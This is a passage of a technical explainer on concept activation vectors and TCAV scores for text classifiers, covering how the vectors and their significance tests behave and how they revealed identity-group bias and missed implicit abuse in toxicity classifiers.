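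The scale of each activation also affects the direction. If one activation is multiplied by 1,000, its entry in the difference-in-means vector is also multiplied by 1,000, but its weight in an unregularised logistic regression is divided by 1,000. Rescaling the activations to a common range before training reduces this effect, though Pahde and colleagues say people often neglect this step.

To test real networks, the researchers needed concepts whose true direction they could measure. They stamped dates onto photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands and changed parts of computer-generated birds, then compared activations with and without the change. In all 13 convolutional layers of one type of image network, the pattern-based CAV was closer to the true direction on all three data sets, while the probe was better at separating the examples. The comparison favours the pattern-based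 CAV somewhat, because the "true direction" is also a difference between activations with and without the concept, but most users want a CAV to represent that difference.

None of these tests used text. The argument applies to any list of activations, but no one has measured the size of the drift in a sentiment classifier. The argument also assumes that the noise is unrelated to the label. The full stops in Captum's positive examples don't average out, so the difference in means would include them, as a probe might. Pahde and colleagues still recommend probes for detecting whether a concept is present.

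### How many random texts are enough

A larger random sample should make the vector vary less between draws. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied how quickly this variation shrinks. They keep the concept examples fixed, draw N random examples many times, and add up the variances of all the entries in the resulting vectors. For the difference in means, only the random average changes between draws, so the result is exact:

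variability = total variance of the random examples' activations / N

Doubling the number of random examples, N, halves the variability. For logistic regression with regularisation, variability also provably falls in proportion to 1/N once N is large, under a few conditions, including that the random examples surround the average concept example. Similar results have been proved for support vector machines.

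Their experiments did include text. They used IMDB with a BERT-based sentiment classifier from Captum and with SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, a small language model. The concepts were hand-picked sets of positive, negative and neutral adjectives. For each N between 10 and 300, they computed 50 CAVs with random texts from a pool of 50,000, and repeated this ten times. Variability fell roughly as 1/N in both models, but how closely it followed that rule depended on the method. For layer 4 of the BERT-based classifier, the fitted curves were:

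| Method | Fitted variability | Reduction from N = 10 to N = 300, by the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 3.27/N | 30 times |
| Logistic regression | 4.27/N + 0.096 | about 5 times |
| Support vector machine | 3.02/N + 0.298 | about 2 times |

The constants in the last two rows represent variation that remained even with up to 300 random texts, though in theory it should eventually disappear. The support vector machine does worst here, and according to Wenkmann and Garreau it is the default in the original TCAV software. This helps explain the trouble Nejadgholi and colleagues had with probes. It also suggests that they could have kept the random texts, since subtracting the average of a large random sample would have been fairly stable and removed the shared part.

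A stable vector doesn't guarantee a stable TCAV score. The score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, so an input with a sensitivity close to zero can change sign after a tiny change in the vector. In most of the settings tested, the variance of the score stopped falling even though the vector was becoming more stable. For logistic regression at layer 4 of the BERT-based classifier, the fitted curve implies a standard deviation of about 0.15 with 300 random texts, so a score of 0.7 in one run could easily be 0.55 in the next. With the difference in means, the standard deviation was about 0.04.

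Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend the difference in means with as many random examples as possible when the vector itself matters, as in steering. For scores, they recommend dividing the random examples among several runs and averaging the results.

However, their theorem covers only the variation that comes from the random examples. Schnoor and colleagues treat the concept examples as a sample too, which gives the difference-in-means vector a covariance with two parts:

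covariance = concept covariance / number of concept examples + contrast covariance / number of contrast examples

With 100 concept sentences and 10,000 random ones, and similar covariances in the two sets, about 99% of the remaining variation comes from the concept sentences, so adding more random sentences would hardly reduce it.

### Regions instead of a single direction

All these methods assume that a single direction can represent the concept everywhere in activation space. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, object that a network may represent a concept clearly without putting its examples on one side of a flat boundary. They imagine an image classifier for tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Training it to separate the four animals does not force it to group the two striped ones, tigers and zebras, together.

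Suppose the activations for tigers are near (1, 1), zebras near (−1, −1), lions near (1, −1) and cows near (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, but no straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones. Both groups average (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero, even though the activations for striped and plain animals are clearly separate.

Crabbé and van der Schaar use a measure of how close a point h is to the examples:

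concept density at h = average closeness to concept examples − average closeness to contrast examples

A function called a kernel defines how close two points are. The method mostly uses the Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ² × distance²), which is 1 for identical points and falls towards zero with distance, at a rate set by γ. The concept activation region is roughly where the density is positive. In practice, a support vector machine with the same kernel finds this region, so the boundary can curve and the region can have several separate parts.

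The gradient of the density at a particular text's activations still gives a direction. It points towards where the concept becomes denser, so it can differ from text to text. If closeness is the dot product of two lists of activations, the gradient is the same everywhere and equals the difference-in-means vector, so the single direction is a special case of the curved version.

The researchers tried the method on text in what they call a toy experiment. They trained a small convolutional network on IMDB and took activations from its second-to-last layer. The concept examples were 90 sentences containing positive adjectives, and the contrast examples were 90 sentences from the Gutenberg poems, which they checked for positive adjectives. On 60 new sentences, half from each group, the region classifier was 87% accurate.

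With only 60 sentences, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 93%. More importantly, the paper reports no linear probe on the same sentences, so the test doesn't show that positive adjectives need a curved region. As with Captum's examples, the classifier could also have recognised poetry instead of the absence of positive adjectives.

The comparisons with linear probes all used data other than text. Regions were substantially more accurate than the probes in networks for handwritten digits, heartbeats and bird photographs, but in a repeat of the bird test with a different network, they led by only 89% to 87%. Later work directly measures whether sentiment has a curved shape in language models.

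### Choosing a layer and a token

Every method above computes its vector from the activations of one layer, so the vector is specific to that layer. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier research that found different directions for the same concept at different layers. According to Pahde and colleagues, image networks learn simple concepts such as colours and edges in early layers and more abstract ones closer to the output. By analogy, an early vector for positive sentiment might mostly represent words like "wonderful", while a later one might also reflect a "not" in front of them. None of the experiments above tested this.

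A late layer therefore seems the natural choice for sentiment, but it leaves less of the network to examine. Nejadgholi and colleagues took their vectors from the output of the RoBERTa encoder, so their gradients cover only the steps from the encoder's summary of the text to the class score. If those steps were linear, the gradient would be the same for every text. The sensitivity to a given vector would then have the same sign for every text, and the TCAV score for that vector could only be 0 or 1.

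In a transformer, the analyst must also choose which tokens' activations to use. One option is to join the activations for all tokens into one long list. This requires texts of equal length and makes the vector depend on word order. Suppose a model has one activation per token, with a value of 3 for "good" and 0 for "film". Then "good film" becomes (3, 0) and "film good" becomes (0, 3). A concept vector made only from examples like "good film" would miss praise in the second position.

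Averaging over the tokens gives 1.5 for both orders and works for any length. But a single "good" among ten tokens gives only 0.3, so a short concept sentence and a long review with the same adjective get very different averages. If the concept examples are shorter than the contrast examples, the vector may partly represent length.

Many language models process text from left to right, so each token's activations can depend only on that token and the ones before it. The last token's activations are a common choice for representing an example because only they can reflect the whole text. But they also reflect which token comes last, so if every concept example ends with an adjective and every contrast example ends with a noun, the vector may partly represent the difference between adjectives and nouns. Ending all the examples with the same punctuation mark avoids this particular difference.

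The [CLS] token in BERT-type models is convenient because it appears in every text, but its usefulness depends on the layer. Before the first layer, its activations are identical for all texts, so a difference in means there would be zero. Information about the text reaches it only as the layers mix the tokens. At the last layer, the usual classifier uses only [CLS], so the gradients for the other tokens are zero. Adding a vector from the word "wonderful" at that layer to that word's activations would therefore not change the prediction, even if the vector represented praise very well.

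## How a concept's influence on a prediction is scored

A concept vector is a direction in a layer's activations that points toward the example texts. Kim and colleagues test whether the classifier uses this direction by moving the activations slightly along it and measuring how the class score changes.

### Conceptual sensitivity

The chosen layer divides the network in two. The first part turns a text into activations a, and the remaining part, h, turns a into the raw score for a class, before any conversion to a probability. If v is a concept vector of length 1, the text's conceptual sensitivity is:

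sensitivity = limit of [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε as ε shrinks to zero

This is a directional derivative, the rate at which h changes in the direction v. For a tiny step, the effects of the separate activations add up, as they did for the praise arrow, so:

sensitivity = gradient of h at a · v

Suppose a layer has two activations, the first for how favourable the words are and the second for how much negation the text contains. The rest of the network computes h = a₁ × (1 − 2a₂), so full negation (a₂ = 1) reverses the effect of a favourable word. The gradient is (1 − 2a₂, −2a₁), and the CAV for "positive adjectives" is (1, 0). Four favourable reviews might give these numbers:

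| Review | Activations | Score for "positive" | Gradient | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A wonderful film" | (2, 0) | 2 | (1, −4) | 1 |
| "Great fun, no filler" | (2, 0.2) | 1.2 | (0.6, −4) | 0.6 |
| "Lovely, though not flawless" | (1, 0.49) | 0.02 | (0.02, −2) | 0.02 |
| "Never dull" | (−1, 1) | 1 | (−1, 2) | −1 |

The last row is easy to check by hand. Moving "Never dull" from (−1, 1) to (−0.9, 1) lowers its score from 1 to 0.9, a fall of 0.1 for a step of 0.1. This makes sense because a more positive word after "never" makes the review less favourable.

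### Counting the signs

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 3/4, or 0.75. The score always lies between 0 and 1, which makes concepts easy to compare. It measures how consistently a concept pushes the prediction in one direction, regardless of how strongly, so a weak concept can score higher than a strong one. For example, a concept with a sensitivity of 0.001 for every review scores 1, while a concept with sensitivities of 5, 5, 5 and −0.001 scores 0.75. A sensitivity of exactly zero counts the same as a negative one, so a score of 0 can mean either opposition or no effect.

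Counting signs also helps explain the unstable scores that Wenkmann and Garreau found. If a different draw of random texts turned the CAV by about one degree, to roughly (1, 0.02), the sensitivity of "Lovely, though not flawless" would be 0.02 − 0.04 = −0.02. The other three sensitivities would hardly change, but the TCAV score would fall from 0.75 to 0.5.

Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the size of the sensitivities instead. Captum has a second score for this, but its documentation and code define it differently. According to Captum's *Concept-based Interpretability*, the score is the sum of the positive sensitivities divided by the sum of the absolute values of all sensitivities, which is 1.62/2.62, or 0.62, for the four reviews. The source code computes the average sensitivity, which is 0.155. On the documented scale 0.5 is neutral, so a user relying on the documentation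 would read 0.155 as a strong negative influence when it is a mild positive one.

### When the read-out is linear

If everything after the chosen layer is linear, every text has the same gradient, so the TCAV score for one vector can only be 0 or 1, and scoring more texts adds no information. With h = a₁ − 0.5a₂, for example, all four reviews have the gradient (1, −0.5). Their sensitivity to the CAV (1, 0) is 1, so the TCAV score is 1. Their sensitivity to the CAV (0, 1) is −0.5, so the score is 0.

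Using the probability from a logistic output instead of the raw score multiplies the gradient by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This factor is always positive, so the sign of the concept's influence stays the same.

LIT's tutorial recommends choosing the layer closest to the prediction, where the read-out is most likely to be linear. If it is linear, an average score of 0.8 over several CAVs means that 80% of them had a positive effect, not that the concept had a positive effect on the prediction for 80% of the reviews.

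### Testing against chance

Any two sets of texts produce a vector, even two random sets, so a score needs a comparison with chance. Kim and colleagues keep the concept examples, draw new random examples, compute a new CAV and score it, typically 500 times. They then use a two-sided t-test to find out whether the average score differs from 0.5:

t = (average score − 0.5) / (s / √n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of runs. Suppose five runs give scores of 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 0.75 and 1. The average is 0.75, s is 0.177 and t is 3.16. If the true average were 0.5, a t at least this far from zero would occur about 3.4% of the time, so the p-value is 0.034.

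The p-value of 0.034 is below the usual cut-off of 0.05, but Kim and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the cut-off by the number of tests. They divide by two, which lowers the cut-off to 0.025, so this concept would fail. The correction matters more when an analyst tries many concepts. With twenty independent tests of irrelevant concepts at 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. *Detecting Concepts*, a textbook chapter, recommends the correction in practice but leaves it out of its worked example, which uses ten random sets.

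The baseline of 0.5 comes from symmetry. Swapping two random sets reverses the vector between them, so positive and negative sensitivities are equally likely. Averaged CAVs lack this symmetry because they involve no subtraction. In the studies by Nejadgholi and colleagues, the random tweets scored 0. For averaged CAVs, the scores of a random concept are a better baseline than 0.5.

LIT, a tool from Google's PAIR team, always uses a random baseline. According to the team's documentation, *Components and Features*, the tool computes 15 CAVs from the concept examples and random sets of the same size, and another 15 from pairs of random sets. It then compares the two groups' scores with a t-test and rejects the concept if the p-value is above 0.05.

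### What a significant result establishes

A significant result means that the class score responds consistently to the direction defined by these particular examples, but not necessarily to the named concept. If every example of "positive adjectives" is full of punctuation, that punctuation is present in all 500 runs, and the test cannot separate its effect from that of the adjectives.

Even a meaningless set of texts can pass the test, because each run redraws the random examples but keeps the same concept examples. For example, the "concept" could be 50 random texts, tested with a linear read-out and difference-in-means vectors. By chance, the average of these 50 texts will lie to one side of the average for all texts, and it stays there in every run. If it lies one standard deviation towards the class, which is common, about 84% of the runs score 1 and the rest score 0. With 500 runs,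 t is about 21, and adding more runs makes the false result look more certain.

This is inferred from the arithmetic, and it is unclear how often it happens in real sentiment classifiers. The test still catches some bad vectors. In Kim and colleagues' image network, it removed CAVs for "dotted" that had scored high for zebras. A safer procedure would compute average scores for many random "concepts" in the same way and check whether the real concept's score differs clearly from theirs.

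Statistical significance is also weak evidence that a concept is important. With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.15, an average score of 0.52 differs from 0.5 with a p-value of about 0.003.

### One vector or many

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random examples among several runs and averaging the scores. Schnoor, Said and colleagues argue against this in *α-TCAV* (2026), because smaller sets give noisier vectors, which more often get the sign of a text's sensitivity wrong. Suppose one vector is computed from all the examples, and a text's true sensitivity is two standard deviations above zero. That vector gets the sign right 98% of the time. Dividing the examples into four groups doubles the standard deviation, so each vector gets the sign right only 84% of the time. The average of the four scores varies less, but it is closer to 0.5 than it should be.

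Their alternative is to compute one vector from all the examples and replace each yes-or-no vote with a graded one:

vote = Φ(sensitivity / standard deviation of the sensitivity)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The standard deviation measures how much that text's sensitivity would vary if one redrew the examples. If it is 0.1 for all four reviews in the table, the votes are 1, 1, 0.58 and 0, and they average 0.64. After the one-degree turn, the third vote drops to 0.42 and the average to 0.61, whereas the ordinary TCAV score fell from 0.75 to 0.5.

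Schnoor and colleagues assume that the noise is normally distributed and that neither sign is more likely in advance, so each vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. They tested the method on bird photographs, not on text. It would make borderline concepts easier to recognise, but it doesn't measure how strongly a concept affects the prediction, since even a tiny positive sensitivity gets a vote of nearly 1 if the estimate is precise enough.

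### Relative concepts

CAVs for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often point in similar directions. To tell them apart, Kim and colleagues train the probe on one concept against the other instead of against random examples. With more than two concepts, the probe can be trained on one against all the others, such as stripes against dots and mesh.

For difference-in-means vectors, the random average cancels out:

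sensitivity to C against D = sensitivity to C − sensitivity to D

The two sensitivities on the right must use vectors that have not been rescaled to length 1. If the sensitivities to "witty" and "funny" are 1.0 and 0.9 for every review, "witty" scores 1 against "funny", even though the two have nearly the same effect. If both sensitivities are 5, the score is 0, because their difference is zero and only positive differences count. A relative score therefore shows which concept moves the prediction more towards the class, and a concept with no effect can still score higher than one with a negative effect.

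### "Acting", "music" and "actress"

LIT's tutorial applies this method to its film-review classifier, using the [CLS] activations. The concept "acting", defined by the 28 reviews from the keyword search, scores about 0.91 for positive sentiment. Neither "music" nor the relative concept "actor" against "actress" is significant.

The tutorial describes the result for the "acting" concept as a strong positive effect and longer bars as showing greater influence. Since the score counts only the sign of each effect, not its size, "consistent" would be more accurate than "strong".

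The 28 acting reviews may be more favourable than others, and this alone could produce such a score. Suppose a classifier with a linear read-out ignores acting and responds only to favourable language. Half of all reviews are favourable, compared with 18 of the 28 acting reviews. Each run compares these 28 with 28 random reviews, and the resulting vector raises the positive score whenever fewer than 18 of the random reviews are favourable. This happens 91% of the time, so the score averages 0.91 over many runs, even though acting plays no part in the prediction.

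The number 18 was invented to match the tutorial's result. The real classifier can't be quite this simple if the displayed score is the average of the 15 runs, because fifteen zeros and ones can average 0.87 or 0.93 but not 0.91. The example still shows how small an imbalance is enough. A random set of 28 reviews would contain at least 18 favourable ones about 9% of the time.

The classifier may instead have learned to treat mentions of acting as evidence that a review is favourable, because the reviews it trained on had the same imbalance. The score would then describe the classifier accurately. One could distinguish the two explanations by contrasting the acting reviews with other reviews that are favourable equally often. If the score stayed near 0.91, the topic itself would be the more likely cause.

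The negative results are weak evidence too. The tutorial doesn't give the number of music reviews, and a test on a small set could easily miss an effect. For relative concepts, PAIR would ideally have about 100 examples of each, enough for about 15 runs on separate subsets. With fewer, the tool tries several subset sizes and returns one that gives a significant result. This search makes false positives more likely, so it is somewhat reassuring that "actor" against "actress" still gave no significant result. However, at most 28 of the reviews contain "actor", so there could still be a small effect. Every review exists in both versions, so the user can compare the classifier's two scores directly and doesn't really need a vector here.

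### Captum's mirrored vectors

The Captum tutorial tests "positive adjectives" at two layers of a small convolutional network trained on IMDB, using five sets of random verse as contrast. It scores only six sentences, three favourable (such as "We loved that show") and three unfavourable (such as "It is a terrible movie"). With three sentences in a group, a TCAV score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

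In the tutorial's charts, positive adjectives score high for the favourable sentences and lower than the neutral concept for the unfavourable ones. The network has a single output, so the gradients for both groups refer to the same score. A step towards positive adjectives apparently moves that score in opposite directions for good and bad reviews. One would expect praise to make a bad review look better too, except perhaps after "not", as in "It was not a good movie".

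One possible reason is word position, though three sentences are too few to tell. Each filter in this network passes on only its strongest response in the sentence, so the gradient picks out different positions in different sentences, and the CAV has a separate entry for each position.

The tutorial then runs a t-test between the five scores for positive adjectives and the five for neutral text. These look like ten measurements, but they are five. For two concepts, Captum's default classifier learns a single list of weights, w. The code returns w for one concept and −w for the other, with the comment "We split it in two". Every sensitivity to the neutral concept is therefore the sensitivity to positive adjectives with its sign reversed, and unless some are exactly zero:

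neutral score = 1 − positive-adjectives score

In the sample output in Captum's documentation, the two concepts' scores add up to 1, with pairs such as 0.58 and 0.42 or 0.62 and 0.38. If one concept scores high, the other has to score low.

Using each result twice makes the p-value too small, because it multiplies t by √2 and raises the degrees of freedom from four to eight, compared with a test of the five original scores against 0.5. Suppose the five scores for positive adjectives are 1, 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. Testing them against 0.5 gives a p-value of 0.135, which is not significant, but testing them against their mirror images gives 0.029, and the concept would count as important under the tutorial's rule.

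Testing the five scores against 0.5, or against scores from CAVs computed from pairs of neutral sets, would avoid the double counting. Neither test would make up for the small number of sentences. The p-value reflects only the variation between sets of verse, so it cannot show whether the result would hold for a fourth favourable sentence.

### Weighting tokens by attention

The scores described so far use one list of activations per text. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) proposes a score that uses every token's activations. It relies on attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on every other token when a layer combines their activations.

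They train a probe on the activations of individual tokens to get a CAV, v, and compute a sensitivity for each token:

token sensitivity = attention from [CLS] to the token × (gradient for the token · v)

The attention is an average over the layer's attention heads, which each compute their own weights in parallel. An input's sensitivity is the average of its token sensitivities, and the final score is again the share of inputs with positive sensitivity.

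Suppose three tokens have unweighted sensitivities of 0.5, −0.2 and −0.6. Their average is −0.1, so the text counts as having a negative sensitivity to the concept. If the attention weights from [CLS] to these tokens are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the weighted sensitivities are 0.3, −0.06 and −0.06. Their average is 0.06, which makes the text's sensitivity positive.

The researchers use the weighting because of a pattern they saw in an image transformer. In early layers, [CLS] attends to all tokens about equally, while sensitivities vary widely between tokens. In later layers, the sensitivities become more alike and attention concentrates on a few tokens. The researchers suspect that attention has by then spread information about the concept across the image, so the weights help pick out the tokens that matter for the prediction.

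The weighting counts some of a token's influence twice, because the token's gradient already includes its influence through later attention. At the last layer, only [CLS] has a nonzero gradient, so the weighting cannot change the sign and the score equals an ordinary TCAV score for the [CLS] activations.

Eggen and colleagues tested their score with 200 images per class and 50 CAVs per concept, using relative concepts built from 120 images on each side. In most cases, the concept they expected to matter most for a class scored highest in the deeper layers, but the maps of individual tokens were less consistent. At the same layer, the spots on one dalmatian had positive sensitivities for "dotted", while some of the spots on another had negative ones. The researchers claim that their score includes more information about the model than the original does, not that it is more correct.

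All of these concept tests used images. The paper also covers BERT models trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and IMDB, but only for a separate method that estimates how much each token contributes to a prediction. The concept score should work on text in principle, though Eggen and colleagues point out that building good sets of concept examples for text can take a lot of work.

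## What the scores showed about sentiment in toxicity classifiers

Nejadgholi and colleagues used TCAV scores to test whether a toxicity classifier relies on sentiment, and whether that reliance changes with who the comment is about. Negative sentiment is a reasonable but unreliable clue to toxicity. One of their examples, "You are so smart for a woman", is an insult phrased as a compliment.

### Negative adjectives and the toxicity label

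The classifier is an openly available RoBERTa model trained on more than 1.8 million online comments. It gives each text a separate probability for each label. The team studied six labels: toxicity, obscene, identity attack, insult, threat and sexually explicit. They left out severe toxicity because only eight training comments were rated above 0.5 for it. The team scored 100 averaged CAVs on 1,000 random tweets for each of the five sets of "They are ___" sentences and each of the two control sets (swear words and random tweets).

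They also ran a check that needs no vectors. They added the concept sentences themselves to random tweets and measured how much the predicted probabilities rose. "I saw these people." has a toxicity probability of 0.01, for instance. Adding "They are terrible." raises it to 0.56, while adding "They are wonderful." leaves it at 0.01. The average results for the two labels that responded to sentiment were:

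| Concept | Toxicity: TCAV score | Toxicity: rise in probability | Insult: TCAV score | Insult: rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| Negative | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Positive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Very positive | 0 | −0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Swear words | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| Random tweets | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

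Very negative adjectives scored about as high as swear words. Neutral and positive adjectives scored 0, the same as the random tweets. For the other four labels, no level of sentiment scored above 0.01, although swear words scored 0.75 for obscene and 0.70 for sexually explicit. The rises in probability support the main result well because they come from the classifier's output on real changes to the text.

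The 100 toxicity scores for very negative adjectives averaged 0.87, with a standard deviation of only 0.04. If the read-out were linear, each score would be 0 or 1, and the standard deviation would be about 0.34. The gradient must therefore differ between tweets, and 0.87 is close to the share of tweets for which a step towards very negative words raised the toxicity score. A higher score didn't always come with a stronger effect. Negative adjectives scored much higher for insult than for toxicity, but they raised the insult probability slightly less than the toxicity probability.

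### When the sentence names a group

In the second experiment, which replaced "They" with the names of groups, the pattern changed considerably. These are the toxicity scores:

| Subject | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| These things | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| These people | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Trans people | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
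| Immigrants | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |
| Muslims | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Black people | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Gay people | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Disabled people | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ideally, every group would have scores like those for "These people". But sentences like "Black people are wonderful" pushed most tweets towards the toxicity label, and the scores for identity attack were even higher, at 0.97 to 0.99 for very positive statements about Muslims, Black people and gay people. Sentences about gay people also scored between 0.73 and 0.88 for the "sexually explicit" label at every level of sentiment.

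In Nejadgholi and colleagues' results for the insult label, very positive statements scored 0 for every group, so the classifier did respond to praise for that label. These scores don't support their claim that praise of Black people would also raise the probability of the insult label.

The classifier made the opposite error for disabled people. Negative statements about them scored 0.01 for toxicity and 0.13 for insult, compared with 0.83 and 0.92 for "These people". The team concludes that the classifier ignores even very negative statements about disabled people, but this is a little too strong, because very negative statements scored 0.41 and 0.70.

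An averaged CAV for "Black people are wonderful" includes the group's name as well as the praise, so a high score could mean, as the team interprets it, that the name outweighs the adjective. But praise could have a large effect even when the score is near 1, and the paper doesn't report how much the probability rises for the sentences about groups, so it is unclear how much a compliment would change the classifier's output.

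The classifier's training objective already included a measure of bias against comments that mention identity groups. The team takes this as a sign that optimising for fair outcomes doesn't guarantee a fair process. They suggest adding praise of the over-flagged groups and hostile statements about disabled people to the training data. They also warn that good scores wouldn't prove a model is fair, that someone has to choose the groups in advance, and that the method can't assess how a classifier treats texts written by members of a group.

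Other researchers have found a similar dependence on group names by editing texts. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT and RoBERTa on a version of the same comments and searched automatically for surface patterns associated with the toxic label. Six of the ten patterns they kept contained identity words. When a language model rewrote comments to remove the patterns, predicted toxicity fell for all ten in both classifiers. The edits often removed several patterns at once, so each measured drop is an upper limit on the effect of that pattern alone.

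Language models used as hate-speech classifiers still have the problem, though to very different degrees. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) swapped only the group name in hateful test sentences. The swap changed the verdict for 10.5% of sentence templates with the model Hy4, but only 0.9% with MiniMax. Hy4 missed hate against women more often than it missed hate in the same sentences about other groups, much as the older classifier overlooked hostility to disabled people.

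### Does the score detect coherence?

Nejadgholi and colleagues take a high TCAV score as evidence that the concept matters for the prediction and that the classifier has learned it as one coherent feature. To test the second claim, they combined the very negative and very positive sentences into a deliberately incoherent concept and compared it with the ordinary negative set.

| Concept | Toxicity: rise in probability | Toxicity: TCAV score | Insult: rise in probability | Insult: TCAV score |
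|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative and very positive together | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Negative | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.77 |

The two concepts raised the probabilities by almost the same amount, but only the coherent one scored well. The team concludes that the score, unlike the rise in probability, can be used to distinguish coherent concepts from incoherent ones.

Simple averaging would produce the same result. A CAV from the mixed set is the average of roughly 25 very negative and 25 very positive sentences, so its sensitivity is about halfway between the sensitivities to the two sets. Suppose these are +1 and −3 for some tweet:

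sensitivity to the mixture = (1 − 3) / 2 = −1

If most tweets are like this one, the mixture scores close to 0. The rise in probability is different because the team measured it for each added sentence and then took the average. Very negative sentences raised toxicity by 0.22 and very positive ones lowered it by 0.01, so an equal mix would average a rise of 0.105, close to the reported 0.11. Positive sentences could offset little of the rise because a typical tweet already has a toxicity probability near zero.

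A better test of coherence would mix unrelated sentences that push the classifier's output in the same direction. We can predict one such result from the scores above. Swear words scored 0.88 for toxicity and very positive statements about Black people scored 0.92, so at least 80% of the tweets must have had positive sensitivity to both. The average of two positive numbers is positive, so a "concept" made of profanity and praise for Black people would score at least about 0.80, even though hardly anyone would call it coherent.

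The experiment shows that opposite examples average out. A surprisingly low score may therefore mean that some of the concept examples are offsetting the others. But a high score is not evidence that the classifier treats the examples as one idea.

### Explicit and implicit abuse

In their earlier study, Nejadgholi and colleagues used concept scores to explain a failure they had already observed. They trained classifiers on abuse from before the pandemic and tested them on two sets of tweets about COVID and Asian people, COVID-HATE and East-Asian Prejudice. They labelled 85% of the hateful tweets in COVID-HATE as explicit, compared with 8% in a sample from East-Asian Prejudice.

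A classifier trained on Wikipedia comments had an AUC of 0.74 on the mostly explicit set and 0.64 on the mostly implicit one. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random abusive text above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. One tweet the classifier missed was "the chinavirus is a biological attack initiated by china".

The team then measured each classifier's TCAV scores for its "abusive" label on 2,000 random tweets:

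| Training data | Explicit anti-Asian abuse | Implicit abuse (East-Asian Prejudice) | Implicit abuse (COVID-HATE) | General hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Explicit Wikipedia abuse only | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| General abusive tweets | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| East-Asian Prejudice | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| COVID-HATE | not tested | 0.35 | not tested | 0.21 |

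The scores fit the classifiers' failure well. All three classifiers trained on older abuse scored high for explicit anti-Asian abuse and 0 for the implicit kind found in the East-Asian Prejudice dataset. A neutral COVID concept scored 0 for every classifier, so mentioning the pandemic was not enough to make a classifier label a text abusive.

Most of these averages have large standard deviations, as one would expect when each vector is made from only five tweets. The Wikipedia classifier's average of 0.75 for general hate has a standard deviation of 0.41. The maximum for scores with that average is 0.43, so most vectors must have scored near 0 or near 1. Roughly three quarters of the vectors therefore raised the abuse score for nearly all texts.

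The COVID-HATE classifier fits the explanation less well. It had an AUC of 0.86 on the mostly implicit tweets, yet the team counts its score of 0.35 as no sensitivity to implicit abuse. Their stated criterion is a t-test against the random concept. With 1,000 vectors, a score of 0.35 is about 25 standard errors above 0, so it should have passed easily. The paper doesn't explain why it didn't.

A score of 0 also doesn't mean that the network has no representation of implicit abuse. In *HatePrototypes*, Proskurina, Carpentier and Velcin (2025) took a BERT model trained on explicit hate and averaged its [CLS] activations separately for the hateful and harmless posts in an implicit hate dataset. Assigning new posts to the closer of the two averages gave an F1 score 28 percentage points higher than using the model's output layer. (F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the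 share of hateful posts that are flagged.) The activations thus contained information about implicit hate that the output layer had not learned to use.

### Choosing training texts by their Degree of Explicitness

To repair the Wikipedia classifier, the team needed to find tweets from which it would learn something new. They turned the concept score into a measure for a single text, the Degree of Explicitness. For each text, they averaged its activations with those of two examples of explicit abuse:

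v = (r₁ + r₂ + r_new) / 3

They repeated this with many pairs of examples and averaged the TCAV scores. The score should stay near 1 if the new text is also explicit abuse, but it drops if the text is something else, because that text moves the vector away from explicit abuse. They then added the tweets with the lowest scores to the training data.

With a linear read-out, the sensitivity to r_new would be the gradient multiplied by the text's activations, which is the raw abuse score minus a constant. Degree of Explicitness would then rank texts in the same order as the abuse score, apart from ties. This is an inference, but the team's own analysis supports it. The classifier called most texts with a low Degree of Explicitness harmless, which was right for the harmless texts and wrong for the abusive ones.

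The comparison method chose the tweets about which the classifier was least confident, meaning those near the border between abusive and harmless. The best results on the East-Asian Prejudice test set were:

| Added training tweets | AUC | F1 | F1 on Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| 3,000 with the lowest Degree of Explicitness | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| 4,000 with the lowest confidence | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
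| The full training set of 16,000 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

This is a large gain from fewer examples, with no loss on the original task. The figures are somewhat optimistic because the team used the same test set to choose the best number of tweets to add. With 5,000 tweets, the two methods had similar F1 scores. The updated classifier also mistakenly flagged slightly more harmless tweets. The comparison omits a simpler method, adding the tweets with the lowest abuse scores. If that method did equally well, the concept vectors would be unnecessary for this purpose.

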